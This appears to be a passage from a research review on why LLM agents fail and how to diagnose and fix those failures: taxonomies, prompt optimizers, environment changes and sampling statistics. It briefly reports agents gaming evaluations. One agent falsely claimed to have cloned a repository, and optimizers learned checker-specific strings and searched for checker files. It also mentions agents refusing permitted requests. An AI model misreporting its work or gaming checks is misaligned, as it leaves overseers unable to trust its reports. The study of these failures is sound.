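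Knowing the cause of a failure makes it easier to repair, whatever the cause is called. When Ma and colleagues gave a team of repair agents only the failed run and the workflow's settings, the agents repaired 16 per cent of the failures. Telling them which block of the workflow was at fault raised this to 35 per cent, and adding the cause raised it to 67 per cent. Failures from poor prompts were among those that were much harder to repair when the agents weren't told the cause.

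### Broken tools and misread results

"The environment caused it" can mean that a tool broke or that the agent mishandled what a working tool returned. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) illustrate this in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* with a failed tool call. If the agent invented an argument for the call, the agent is responsible. If the call was valid but the service was down, the environment is responsible. If the service returned a malformed reply and the agent used it without checking, both contributed. The visible symptom is much the same in all three cases, but restoring the service would fix only the second.

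Li and colleagues attributed 51.7 per cent of 1,196 failures reported on GitHub to the agent, 47.5 per cent to outside conditions and 0.8 per cent to both. The most common type was the failure of an external tool or service (26.3 per cent), followed by the agent misusing a tool (14.9 per cent). By contrast, interface and environment errors make up only 8 per cent of the failure origins in the 95 multi-agent runs.

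This difference probably comes from where the failures were collected. People open a GitHub issue when they see something break and hope a maintainer can fix it. That fits a service that changed its format overnight much better than a badly chosen plan. Researchers who run benchmarks, by contrast, try to keep the tools working. Li and colleagues found a similar split when they compared the GitHub reports with 397 failures described in research papers. Planning failures made up 8.1 per cent of the failures in papers and 0.7 per cent of those on GitHub. They warn that neither collection shows how common a failure is in actual use.

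Misunderstanding the goal seems to account for a small share of the failures in both collections. Of the GitHub failures, 77 per cent arose while the agent was carrying out its plan, and at most 11 per cent arose while it was interpreting the goal or writing the final answer. Two people independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and agreed fairly well on who or what was responsible (a kappa of 0.71).

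Where tools mostly work, the agent's handling of their output is a larger problem than the tools themselves. In the 95 multi-agent runs, ten errors began with a misread or dropped observation and one with the environment. *Aegis* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 agents already had the information they needed in 75 per cent of their failures on airline tasks and 88 per cent on retail tasks. The terminal study, however, attributed about as many failures to outside obstacles as to misread and ignored output combined, so the pattern doesn't hold in every setting.

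Some errors require both a mistake by the agent and a tool that doesn't check its input. In a few of the fabrications, an agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. The agent made the error, but a tool that rejected the path would have exposed it immediately.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one label for essential information that was missing from the model's input and another for information that was present but that the model overlooked. This distinction is easier to apply than "agent or environment" because an annotator can settle it by searching the input. It also helps identify a repair. Whoever writes the prompt, the harness or the tool can address missing information, while overlooked information may need a shorter input, a separate check or a better model.

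### Where taxonomies agree

Single-agent studies classify failures differently from multi-agent studies because there is no coordination between agents to blame. *AgentDebug* introduced AgentErrorBench, a set of annotated failures from household, research and shopping tasks (ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop). Its taxonomy assigns errors to memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined about 10,000 trajectories by seven models on four benchmarks. It divides failures into those in planning and acting, monitoring what happens, and judging the outcome, and links each type to an ability such as keeping track of state, correcting oneself or following a policy.

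TRACE reports that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, so the wording of one benchmark's prompt is unlikely to explain them all. Prompts may still cause some failures, but a taxonomy based on abilities would hide this because it classifies every failure as an ability the agent lacked. For example, an agent that breaks a policy because the policy contradicts itself would be classified as poor at following policies. Neither taxonomy has a main heading for faulty instructions.

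Albayaydh and colleagues compared 27 papers on agent failures, which together named more than sixty kinds of error, and merged these into six groups:

- wrong tools or wrong arguments
- plans that don't satisfy all their constraints at once
- decline over long runs
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe behaviour under attack or under vague instructions
- faults in the benchmarks themselves

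They regard the overlap between separately built taxonomies as better evidence than any one team's consistency. That seems right for tool errors, because a wrong argument in a tool call is easy to recognise and two teams had catalogued such errors in much the same way. The overlap is weaker evidence for broader categories, since later teams have usually read the earlier teams' work. Bi and colleagues, for example, drew on MAST when they made their list. Teams also tend to agree about which part of the agent went wrong, which leaves room to disagree about the cause. Two teams can both place a failure in planning while one blames the model and the other blames the prompt that the planner received.

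### The same errors in successful runs

An error that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones, which is a weakness of all these counts. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked this for debates, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They labelled 3,211 failed debates and 500 that ended correctly, and found at least one error in 91 per cent of the successful ones.

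| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or understanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement on an answer too early | 20% | 71% |
| Failure to correct an earlier mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong framing of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |

Misuse of evidence appeared in more than a third of the failed debates, so a developer who counted errors only in those might reasonably start there, but it was at least as common in the successful debates. Persistent wrong framing was more than seven times as common in failures as in successes. Some of that difference is true by definition, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct something. The labelling model also had notes on the failed debates that included summaries of what had gone wrong, but it wasn't given the outcomes of the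 successful ones, which probably widened the gaps.

MAST's labels also need to be compared between failed and successful runs, because a fault that is common in failed runs can be common in successful ones too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels to both kinds of run by three models. For Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, but for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94 and 50 per cent.

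Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of their debates at a time and compared results on the same questions. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent on questions that require combining several facts. Giving each agent an explicit role, which is a change to its instructions, had no detectable effect.

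## Experiments that change the prompt, the harness or the environment

Trials that change one part of a system and run the agents again, as the debate experiments did, show where a developer can fix an error, but not necessarily where it came from. If an agent loses track of which folder it is in, the mistake is the agent's, but a tool that prints the current folder after every command may still prevent it.

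### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A developer who tunes a prompt by hand reads a few failed runs, guesses what the instructions left out and tries again. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave this job to a language model. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a program that scores each run and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) sets some of the tasks aside for comparing prompts, which is called validation, and uses the rest for training. It then repeats these steps:

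1. Choose one of the prompts found so far.
2. Run the system with that prompt on a small batch of training tasks (three in the original experiments) and record the trajectories.
3. Collect a score for each run and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
4. Give all of this to a language model, which reflects in words on what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
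5. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score doesn't rise.
6. Otherwise, score it on every validation task and add it to the pool.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation tasks.

For step 1, GEPA doesn't simply take the best prompt so far, because repeated attempts to improve one prompt tend to get stuck. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these invented scores on four validation tasks:

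| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

C ties with A on task 1, but A does at least as well on every task and better on two, so GEPA drops C. A and B form the Pareto front. B has the same average as C, but it stays because it contains something that works on task 4. GEPA picks between A and B at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score, so it would rewrite A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. On four tests with Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

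### GEPA's gains on its original tests

GEPA's original evaluation covered six tests. These are the results with GPT-4.1 Mini, in per cent:

| Test | What the system does | Starting prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Gives one response | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | Gives one response | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | Answers, then rewrites the answer | 47.8 | 52.7 |
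| PUPA (protecting private data) | Rewrites a request, sends it to an outside model, rewrites the reply | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | Searches up to three times, summarising in between | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | Searches and summarises, then answers | 38.0 | 69.0 |

The average rose by 12.2 points, about twice the gain of the next best optimizer. With Qwen3 8B it rose by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, gained 3.7 points on the same model, although it used 24,000 runs per test and GEPA never used many more than 7,000. (Reinforcement learning did do better on AIME.)

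Of the six tests, the two in mathematics each involve a single response, and the other four are short pipelines in which the developer fixed the order of the steps. In none of them could the model freely choose its next action or decide when to stop, as it can in an agent loop like the one in Codex. In a preliminary experiment closer to such a loop, an agent wrote code for an AMD processor and revised it up to ten times after reading compiler errors and speed measurements. One prompt from GEPA raised the average use of the processor's vector units from 4 to 27 per cent, though GEPA had tuned that prompt on the same programs.

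The largest gain, on HotpotQA, suggests that a new prompt can remove errors that arise because the model hasn't been told what a step is for. The starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version added an explanation that the query should look for documents the first search had missed, along with examples. The model was presumably already able to write such a query.

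GEPA tunes prompts using sampled trajectories. The reflecting model reads trajectories to diagnose errors, and GEPA chooses among prompts by their scores over many runs. Most of the runs serve only for validation, so GEPA uses only their scores. Agrawal and colleagues report that it needed only 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best results.

Reading three runs at a time is a poor way to find a rare failure pattern. An error that occurs in 5 per cent of runs, like the renaming in the earlier example of 1,000 runs, would appear in only about 14 per cent of batches. Those batches would usually contain it only once, so the reflecting model would have no evidence that it recurs.

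### Lessons for named tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (July 2026) tested GEPA on a real agent loop by using it to tune a terminal agent that ran on GPT-5.5. They gave each of three optimizers 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then tested the resulting agents on those tasks and 10 new ones. In a second round, each optimizer had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

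GEPA could change only the prompt. Meta Harness, in which a coding agent rewrites the program around the model, changed only the harness. RELAI, the company where all three researchers work, developed RELAI-VCL, which could change the prompt, the tools and the harness but rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already do.

The agent attempted each task twice, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful runs:

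| Optimizer | 12 original tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

GEPA improved the agent on its training tasks, but on new tasks the agent did worse than it had without tuning. That difference of three runs out of 20 could easily be chance. The prompt GEPA produced is stronger evidence that it had memorized details of its training tasks.

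That prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. The new text included a general checklist, but also lessons headed with the names of particular tasks. The lesson for a web server setup task was to read the checking script first and make sure that a file, usually called hello.html, was in the right folder. After the second round, the prompt also included phrases that a checker looks for in the output of a statistics program, and the exact start-up message and image size for a build of the game Doom. The agent's score rose to 32 of 44, but by then GEPA had trained on all 22 tasks, so the score is little evidence of how the agent would do on others.

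GEPA itself encourages this by instructing the reflecting model to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", because the assistant may not have it later. In a set of 12 unrelated benchmark tasks, many of these facts apply to only one task, unlike, for example, the returns policy in a company's returns department.

The other two optimizers made more general changes. RELAI-VCL added a note telling the agent not to treat a running service or an open port as proof of success, and to try the finished result as a user would. That advice could prevent the same web server failure without naming the task. But RELAI-VCL also had the harness search for the checker's files before accepting a task as complete. Agents in ordinary use often have no such files, so part of the gain may not carry over.

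Meta Harness repaired the handling of malformed tool calls and the code that detects when a command has finished. A prompt can't repair either, though it might help an agent work around them. In the second round, every new version did worse than the one before, including the version Meta Harness kept, which shortened repetitive terminal output.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that RELAI-VCL's rule against breaking old tasks also filters out narrow fixes, since a shortcut for one task is likely to harm another. They call this an interpretation, and they didn't test RELAI-VCL without the rule. Meta Harness, which has no such rule, did slightly better on the new tasks.

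### Failures that mislead the optimizer

Even with hundreds of training tasks, an optimizer's reflecting model may attribute a failed run to the prompt when the cause was something else, such as a broken web page or an impossible task. *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), whose team included GEPA's first author, examined this problem.

The experiment began with 16 tasks that a better prompt was known to help with, all on a copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code. When these were mixed with easy tasks, the agent eventually solved nearly all 16 using GEPA's prompts. When the added tasks were impossible, or the judge scored them inconsistently, it never solved more than 12 of the 16.

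In one such rewrite, two tasks in the batch were so vague that the agent had little idea where to look. After the agent failed both, the reflecting model added an instruction to explore exhaustively, starting with the agent's own projects. With the old prompt, the agent had found a guide to web accessibility standards in five actions, because the right project was visible on its starting page. With the new one, it searched its own projects, the help pages and several other parts of the site, and used all 30 of its actions without reaching the guide. GEPA still accepted the new prompt, because the number of successes in the batch had risen from 8 to 9.

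In another case, the score rose although the agent had learned nothing useful. The optimizer added an instruction to take some plausible action when a task's target was unclear. The agent then claimed to have cloned a repository when it had only looked up the command, and the LLM judge accepted the claim because the agent had no terminal.

GEPA-Curator adds a model that chooses which tasks to run next. It reads the history of each training task and temporarily skips those that the agent always solves, those that its tools can't solve and those with unreliable scores. It may also select an earlier successful run of a failed task, so that the reflecting model can compare the two. These are the success rates on tasks kept out of training and validation, with gpt-oss-120b as the agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reflecting model:

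| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | GEPA-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four websites (WebArena) | 72.4% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 66.9% | 82.4% | 91.8% |
| Everyday applications (AppWorld), normal tests | 8.9% | 38.0% | 58.7% |
| AppWorld, challenge tests | 5.6% | 27.8% | 46.2% |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52.0% | 75.4% | 84.0% |

With Claude Opus 5 as the reflecting model, GEPA-Curator again beat GEPA on every benchmark except τ-bench, where they tied. Running the Curator costs money, but GEPA-Curator still did better on seven of eight test sets when Yu, Lee and colleagues stopped it before it had spent more than GEPA.

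In this table, GEPA's gains on multi-step agent tasks carried over to new tasks, which seems to contradict the Terminal-Bench result. The most likely explanation is that the tasks here were more alike. For τ-bench, the optimizers trained on only 48 tasks, but all of them concerned the same shop, with the same tools and rules. A lesson about exchanging an order also helps with the next customer, while knowing the image size for Doom helps with only one task. But the agents and budgets also differed, and nobody has varied task similarity while keeping everything else the same.

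On AppWorld's normal tests, GEPA succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Adding either part of the Curator, choosing tasks or showing earlier successes, raised this to 47 per cent, and adding both raised it to 59 per cent. Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task requires repeated runs and a full record of each, so some of the apparent gain from prompt tuning comes from reading trajectories better.

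### Better prompts or a different team?

Some failures may persist however the prompt is worded, because the system never gives an agent the chance to correct them. After building MAST, their taxonomy of failures in teams of agents, Cemri and colleagues tested this by improving two systems by hand. In each, they compared clearer prompts with a new workflow.

The first change to ChatDev, which simulates a software company, was to rewrite the role descriptions so that junior agents could no longer end a discussion without the agreement of senior ones. Success on a small set of programming requests rose from 25 to 34 per cent. The second change was a new workflow that sent work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that every review comment had been dealt with, up to a fixed number of rounds. This raised success to 41 per cent, a larger gain than the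 prompt change produced, but the system still failed most requests.

A new workflow does not always raise accuracy more than a better prompt does. The other system solved school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer raised its accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier left it at about 85.5 per cent. With GPT-4o, accuracy was about 89 per cent with either change.

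*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an automated version of this trial, in which AI rewrote a multi-agent programming system that often showed MAST's failure modes. The three attempts differed in what the AI could change:

| What the AI could change | Main result of the rewriting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original system) | | 40% |
| Agent definitions and how agents communicate | Better management of context | 47% |
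| Verification and the flow of messages | New checks and message routes | 53% |
| Number and types of agents | Verification removed | 30% |

The attempt that could change the team itself did worst, and *Let the Barbarians In* attributes the drop to the loss of verification. ChatDev's gain from repeated review is consistent with that explanation. But each rewrite changed several things at once, and nobody added the verification step back to the last version to see whether success recovered.

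### Changing the environment and leaving the agent alone

*Aegis* took the opposite approach to GEPA, altering only what the tools did and returned and leaving the model, its prompting and the tasks unchanged. It used 50 tasks from each of five areas: airline bookings, retail orders, a file system, customer relations and medical records. In each area, it collected failures to analyse from 30 tasks and kept the other 20 for testing the changes.

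They examined 142 failed trajectories by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, with 3,656 turns in all. In each one they found the first part of the task that the agent got wrong and never put right, and assigned it to one of six types. For five of the types they designed a change to the environment. The table gives the number of GPT-4.1's failures on the 150 analysed tasks before and after the changes, added up over the five areas:

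| Type of failure | Change to the environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not finding all the information needed | Tools indicate how much is left to read | 13 | 2 |
| Losing track of its position | Tools state the new position after each move | 3 | 1 |
| Mishandling what a tool returned | Tools return results already sorted or calculated | 14 | 6 |
| Breaking a rule, or refusing a permitted request | Tools reject forbidden actions and label permitted ones | 4 | 4 |
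| Not following the user's instructions | None | 7 | 11 |
| Running out of turns or tokens | Tools also return the result likely to be needed next | 12 | 8 |
| Total | | 53 | 32 |

Averaged over the three models, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the area. All three models now have successors, but the mechanisms don't depend on a particular model. For example, the medical records tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents treated it as the full history. The revised tool also returned the total number of records and the number retrieved so far.

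Many of the mistakes in handling results were simple, such as calculating an average wrongly or failing to pick out the most expensive item. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for each operation, it consistently answered correctly. They concluded that the model could perform the operations but was distracted by the rest of its input. If the items are sorted in advance, the model doesn't have to sort them in the middle of a long run.

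Environment changes can also fit the analysed tasks too closely. Success rose by 11.8 points on those tasks and by 7.0 points on the others. One change calculated the average handling time whenever an agent fetched a list of customer cases, because the benchmark's tasks often required that figure next. This saves a lot of text here, but a company whose staff ask other questions would gain little from it.

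The 6.7-point gain in retail and GEPA's 23 points aren't directly comparable, even though both sets of tasks come from τ-bench. Yu and Lee's team used a different model and removed the conversation with the customer, while *Aegis* kept it. A fair comparison would apply a tuned prompt and an improved environment to the same agent, separately and together, and none of these studies did that.

### Which errors a better prompt can reach

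Prompt tuning works best when the agent lacks a fact or rule that somebody can write down and that applies to later tasks. HotpotQA's second search is one example, and the conventions of a shop or a set of applications are probably another. A prompt could also have warned the medical agents about partial records, though *Aegis* fixed that problem in the tool.

A new prompt is less likely to help when the agent already has the right instruction and doesn't follow it. Most of GPT-4.1's failures in the file system were like this. In one, the agent had to create a file with particular content but wrote its own version. Repeating an instruction may help, but it didn't stop ChatDev from giving its Wordle game a fixed word list.

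Other errors can't be fixed by changing the prompt. A new prompt can't stop a content filter from crashing the harness, or restore a message that the harness dropped before the model read it. It also can't make an impossible task possible, and an optimizer that tries to do so through the prompt can do harm, as the exhaustive-search instruction shows.

A higher score doesn't show which of these errors a change removed. It is the net result of runs that improved and runs that got worse, as in the batch that went from 8 to 9 successes, and a small rise may be noise. Removing one error can also expose another. In the medical tasks, GPT-4.1's failures to find all the records fell from 10 to 0, but total failures fell only from 11 to 5. Agents that now read the full records ran out of tokens in four tasks and broke a rule in one.

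In airline bookings, total failures fell from 12 to 9 after the researchers added checks that reject forbidden changes to a booking and labels that mark which bookings the agent may change. The number of tasks in which GPT-4.1 broke or misapplied the rules stayed at three, though a developer who knew only the new score might well have credited the checks and labels with the improvement.

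## What repeated runs and samples can and cannot reveal

An agent's score can vary by several percentage points between runs with the same setup. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-Bench. They combined three models with two harnesses and two sampling settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in one harness scored between 21.4 and 26.4 per cent. A developer who rewrote the prompt between the lowest and highest of those runs could wrongly credit the new prompt with the five-point gain.

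Setting the sampling temperature to 0 doesn't solve this, although it should make a model repeat itself exactly by always choosing the most likely next token. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change some choices, and the same agent's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. A temperature of 0 can also lower scores. DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness fell from 31.4 per cent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 per cent at 0.

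Averaging several runs does help. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ and the true improvement is δ, the number of complete benchmark runs that each version of the agent needs is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points. With that σ, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 individual task attempts on this benchmark.

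### The same prompt, two different runs

Two runs of the same task usually diverge almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median point of divergence was the 5th token the model wrote, or the 56th at temperature 0. Across the models, runs typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of the trajectory.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the model then searched only the file it assumed was the right one, while in the second it searched a whole folder. The file was the right one, but the first run inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second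 run solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues plausibly argue that small early differences grow into different strategies, but early divergence isn't evidence that errors begin early. Two successful runs presumably diverge just as early, since any change of wording counts as divergence. In the Django example, both runs reached the right file, and nobody restarted the agent from token 94 to test whether the narrower search had lowered its chance of success.

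### Two ways to score several attempts

Researchers estimate pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (k successes out of k) from recorded runs. Suppose an agent has succeeded in c of m runs of a task. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Each formula counts groups of k runs. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs on a task, the runs form 45 pairs. Three pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or 0.93. Twenty-one pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

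DeepSWE-preview in its own training harness solved 34.4 per cent of tasks in a single run, and had a pass@5 of 52.9 per cent and a pass^5 of 15.5 per cent. Comparing these figures with two imaginary agents that have the same single-run score shows what they mean:

| Agent | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same 34.4% chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
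| Always solves some tasks and never solves the rest | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five attempts would include both a success and a failure. For DeepSWE-preview, this gap is 37.4 per cent, more than the share it solves in a single run.

The two measures can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks from five simulated businesses. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the business. But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically clear, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

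### Finding the fragile tasks

Repeated runs can show which tasks an agent solves only sometimes. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe a benchmark of 16 Java programming scenarios drawn from developers' ordinary work. Another language model plays the user, who is relaxed in one version of each scenario and mildly rude in the other. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 five times on all 32 combinations, having chosen a mid-range model because they expected it to be unsteady:

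| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the combinations had mixed results, but the benchmark's overall quality score, which also includes ratings by an LLM judge, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. A developer who watched only that score would have thought the agent was consistent.

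These 16 combinations are good places to look for errors, because each has a failed run and a successful run of the same task to compare. But an agent that solves a task 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, so some of the 15 combinations that appear reliable may also fail sometimes.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, show how approximate such a list can be. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, and the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 25 per cent of them. When they repeated the five runs on 50 of the same tasks, the result changed on 46 per cent. Results also vary with newer models. On Terminal-Bench, agents built on models including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol had mixed results over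 five runs on between 27 and 42 per cent of tasks.

### How much of the variation comes from the tasks

Results differ from one attempt to the next because some tasks are harder than others and because the same task can go either way. Statisticians separate these two sources by splitting the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If task i has success probability pᵢ, then

- the between-task variance is the variance of the pᵢ across tasks
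- the within-task variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The intraclass correlation, written r here, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. Two agents can both average 50 per cent and have different values of r. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, all the variance lies between tasks and r is 1. If it has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task, all the variance lies within tasks and r is 0.

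The counts for GLM-5.1 give a between-task variance of about 0.074 and a within-task variance of 0.128, after a correction for having only five runs of each combination. So r is 0.074 / 0.202, or 0.37. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues report a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040, which makes r 0.78. Sonnet's results are consistent partly because it failed every run on 63 of the 87 tasks. It passed every run on 12 tasks and only some runs on the other 12.

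A higher r is therefore not always better, and r depends on both the agent and the tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two older models 64 times on each question in GAIA. Across the three difficulty levels, r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6 per cent of questions correctly with an r of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2 per cent correctly with an r of 0.63.

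### Ten runs of one task, or one run of ten tasks?

Ten runs of one task say a lot about that task and rather little about the next one. Suppose a developer runs M tasks m times each and averages all the results. As Milletarì and Kundu derive, the variance of this average is

(between-task variance + within-task variance / m) / M

Increasing m shrinks only the within-task part, while increasing M shrinks both. If every run had been on a different task, the variance would have been (between + within) / (M × m). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

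design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

which is the factor by which repetition inflates the variance. Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the number of runs on different tasks that would be equally informative about the agent's general success rate:

| Agent and tasks | r | Design effect for ten runs of a task | Equivalent runs on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, professional tasks | 0.78 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
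| GPT-5, hardest GAIA questions | 0.63 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.1, Java scenarios | 0.37 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions | 0.30 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Treating repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks makes the estimated success rate look more precise than it is. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave an average success rate of 48 per cent. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

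The penalty can be small. When r is zero, a repeated run is as informative as a new scenario. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that talk with users by voice, found more variance between repeated runs than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. r was about 0.3 for task completion and close to zero for some other measures.

For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating each task more often. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, if the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. With GLM-5.1's r of 0.37, the reduction would still be 63 per cent.

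Running four hundred tasks once each would estimate the average better still, but only repeated runs can show which tasks are fragile, or separate hard tasks from a changing hazard as Zhao's paired runs did. The share of the variation in m-run success rates that reflects real differences is mr / (1 + (m − 1)r). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this formula to decide how many runs are needed to compare agents on a task. For GLM-5.1's results, the share is 37 per cent with a single run of each combination and about 75 per cent with five.

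The design effect also doesn't matter to someone who cares only about one fixed set of tasks, such as a company that tests every release on the same suite. Differences between those tasks then add no uncertainty to the average, and more repeats can make it as precise as the budget allows.

### How many runs it takes to see a pattern

An error has to turn up in the sample before anybody can recognise it. If a failure pattern has prevalence q, one run lacks it with probability 1 − q, and n independent runs all lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

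1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance, a developer needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) runs, which is roughly 3 / q when q is small:

| Prevalence | Chance of seeing it in 50 runs | In 300 runs | In 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 2% | 14% | 39% | 5,990 |

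The last row matters for agents in wide use. Suppose an agent has completed 100,000 runs, 50 of which contain the same serious error, and a team examines a random 1 per cent of all the runs. Each of the 50 has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the team has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing all of them.

One sighting also doesn't show that an error recurs. In the same sample, the chance of catching at least two of the 50 is 9 per cent. If a pattern occurs in 1 per cent of runs, it takes 473 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice, compared with 299 to see it at least once. These figures hold only if the reader recognises the error every time, and mistakes by human or LLM judges distort prevalence estimates further.

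Repeating runs on the same tasks, instead of trying new ones, can make a developer much less likely to find an unknown error. If a pattern appears in every run of 1 per cent of tasks and never in the others, a sample of 300 runs on 300 different tasks will find it 95 per cent of the time. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks will find it only 26 per cent of the time, because the sample must include at least one affected task. If the pattern instead had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any run of any task, both samples would find it 95 per cent of the time. A developer looking for an unknown error can't tell beforehand which case applies, so it is safer to spread the runs over many tasks.

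When the behaviour is already known, extrapolation can partly make up for a shortage of runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt in a small test set is to produce the behaviour, even if the model hasn't yet done it. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

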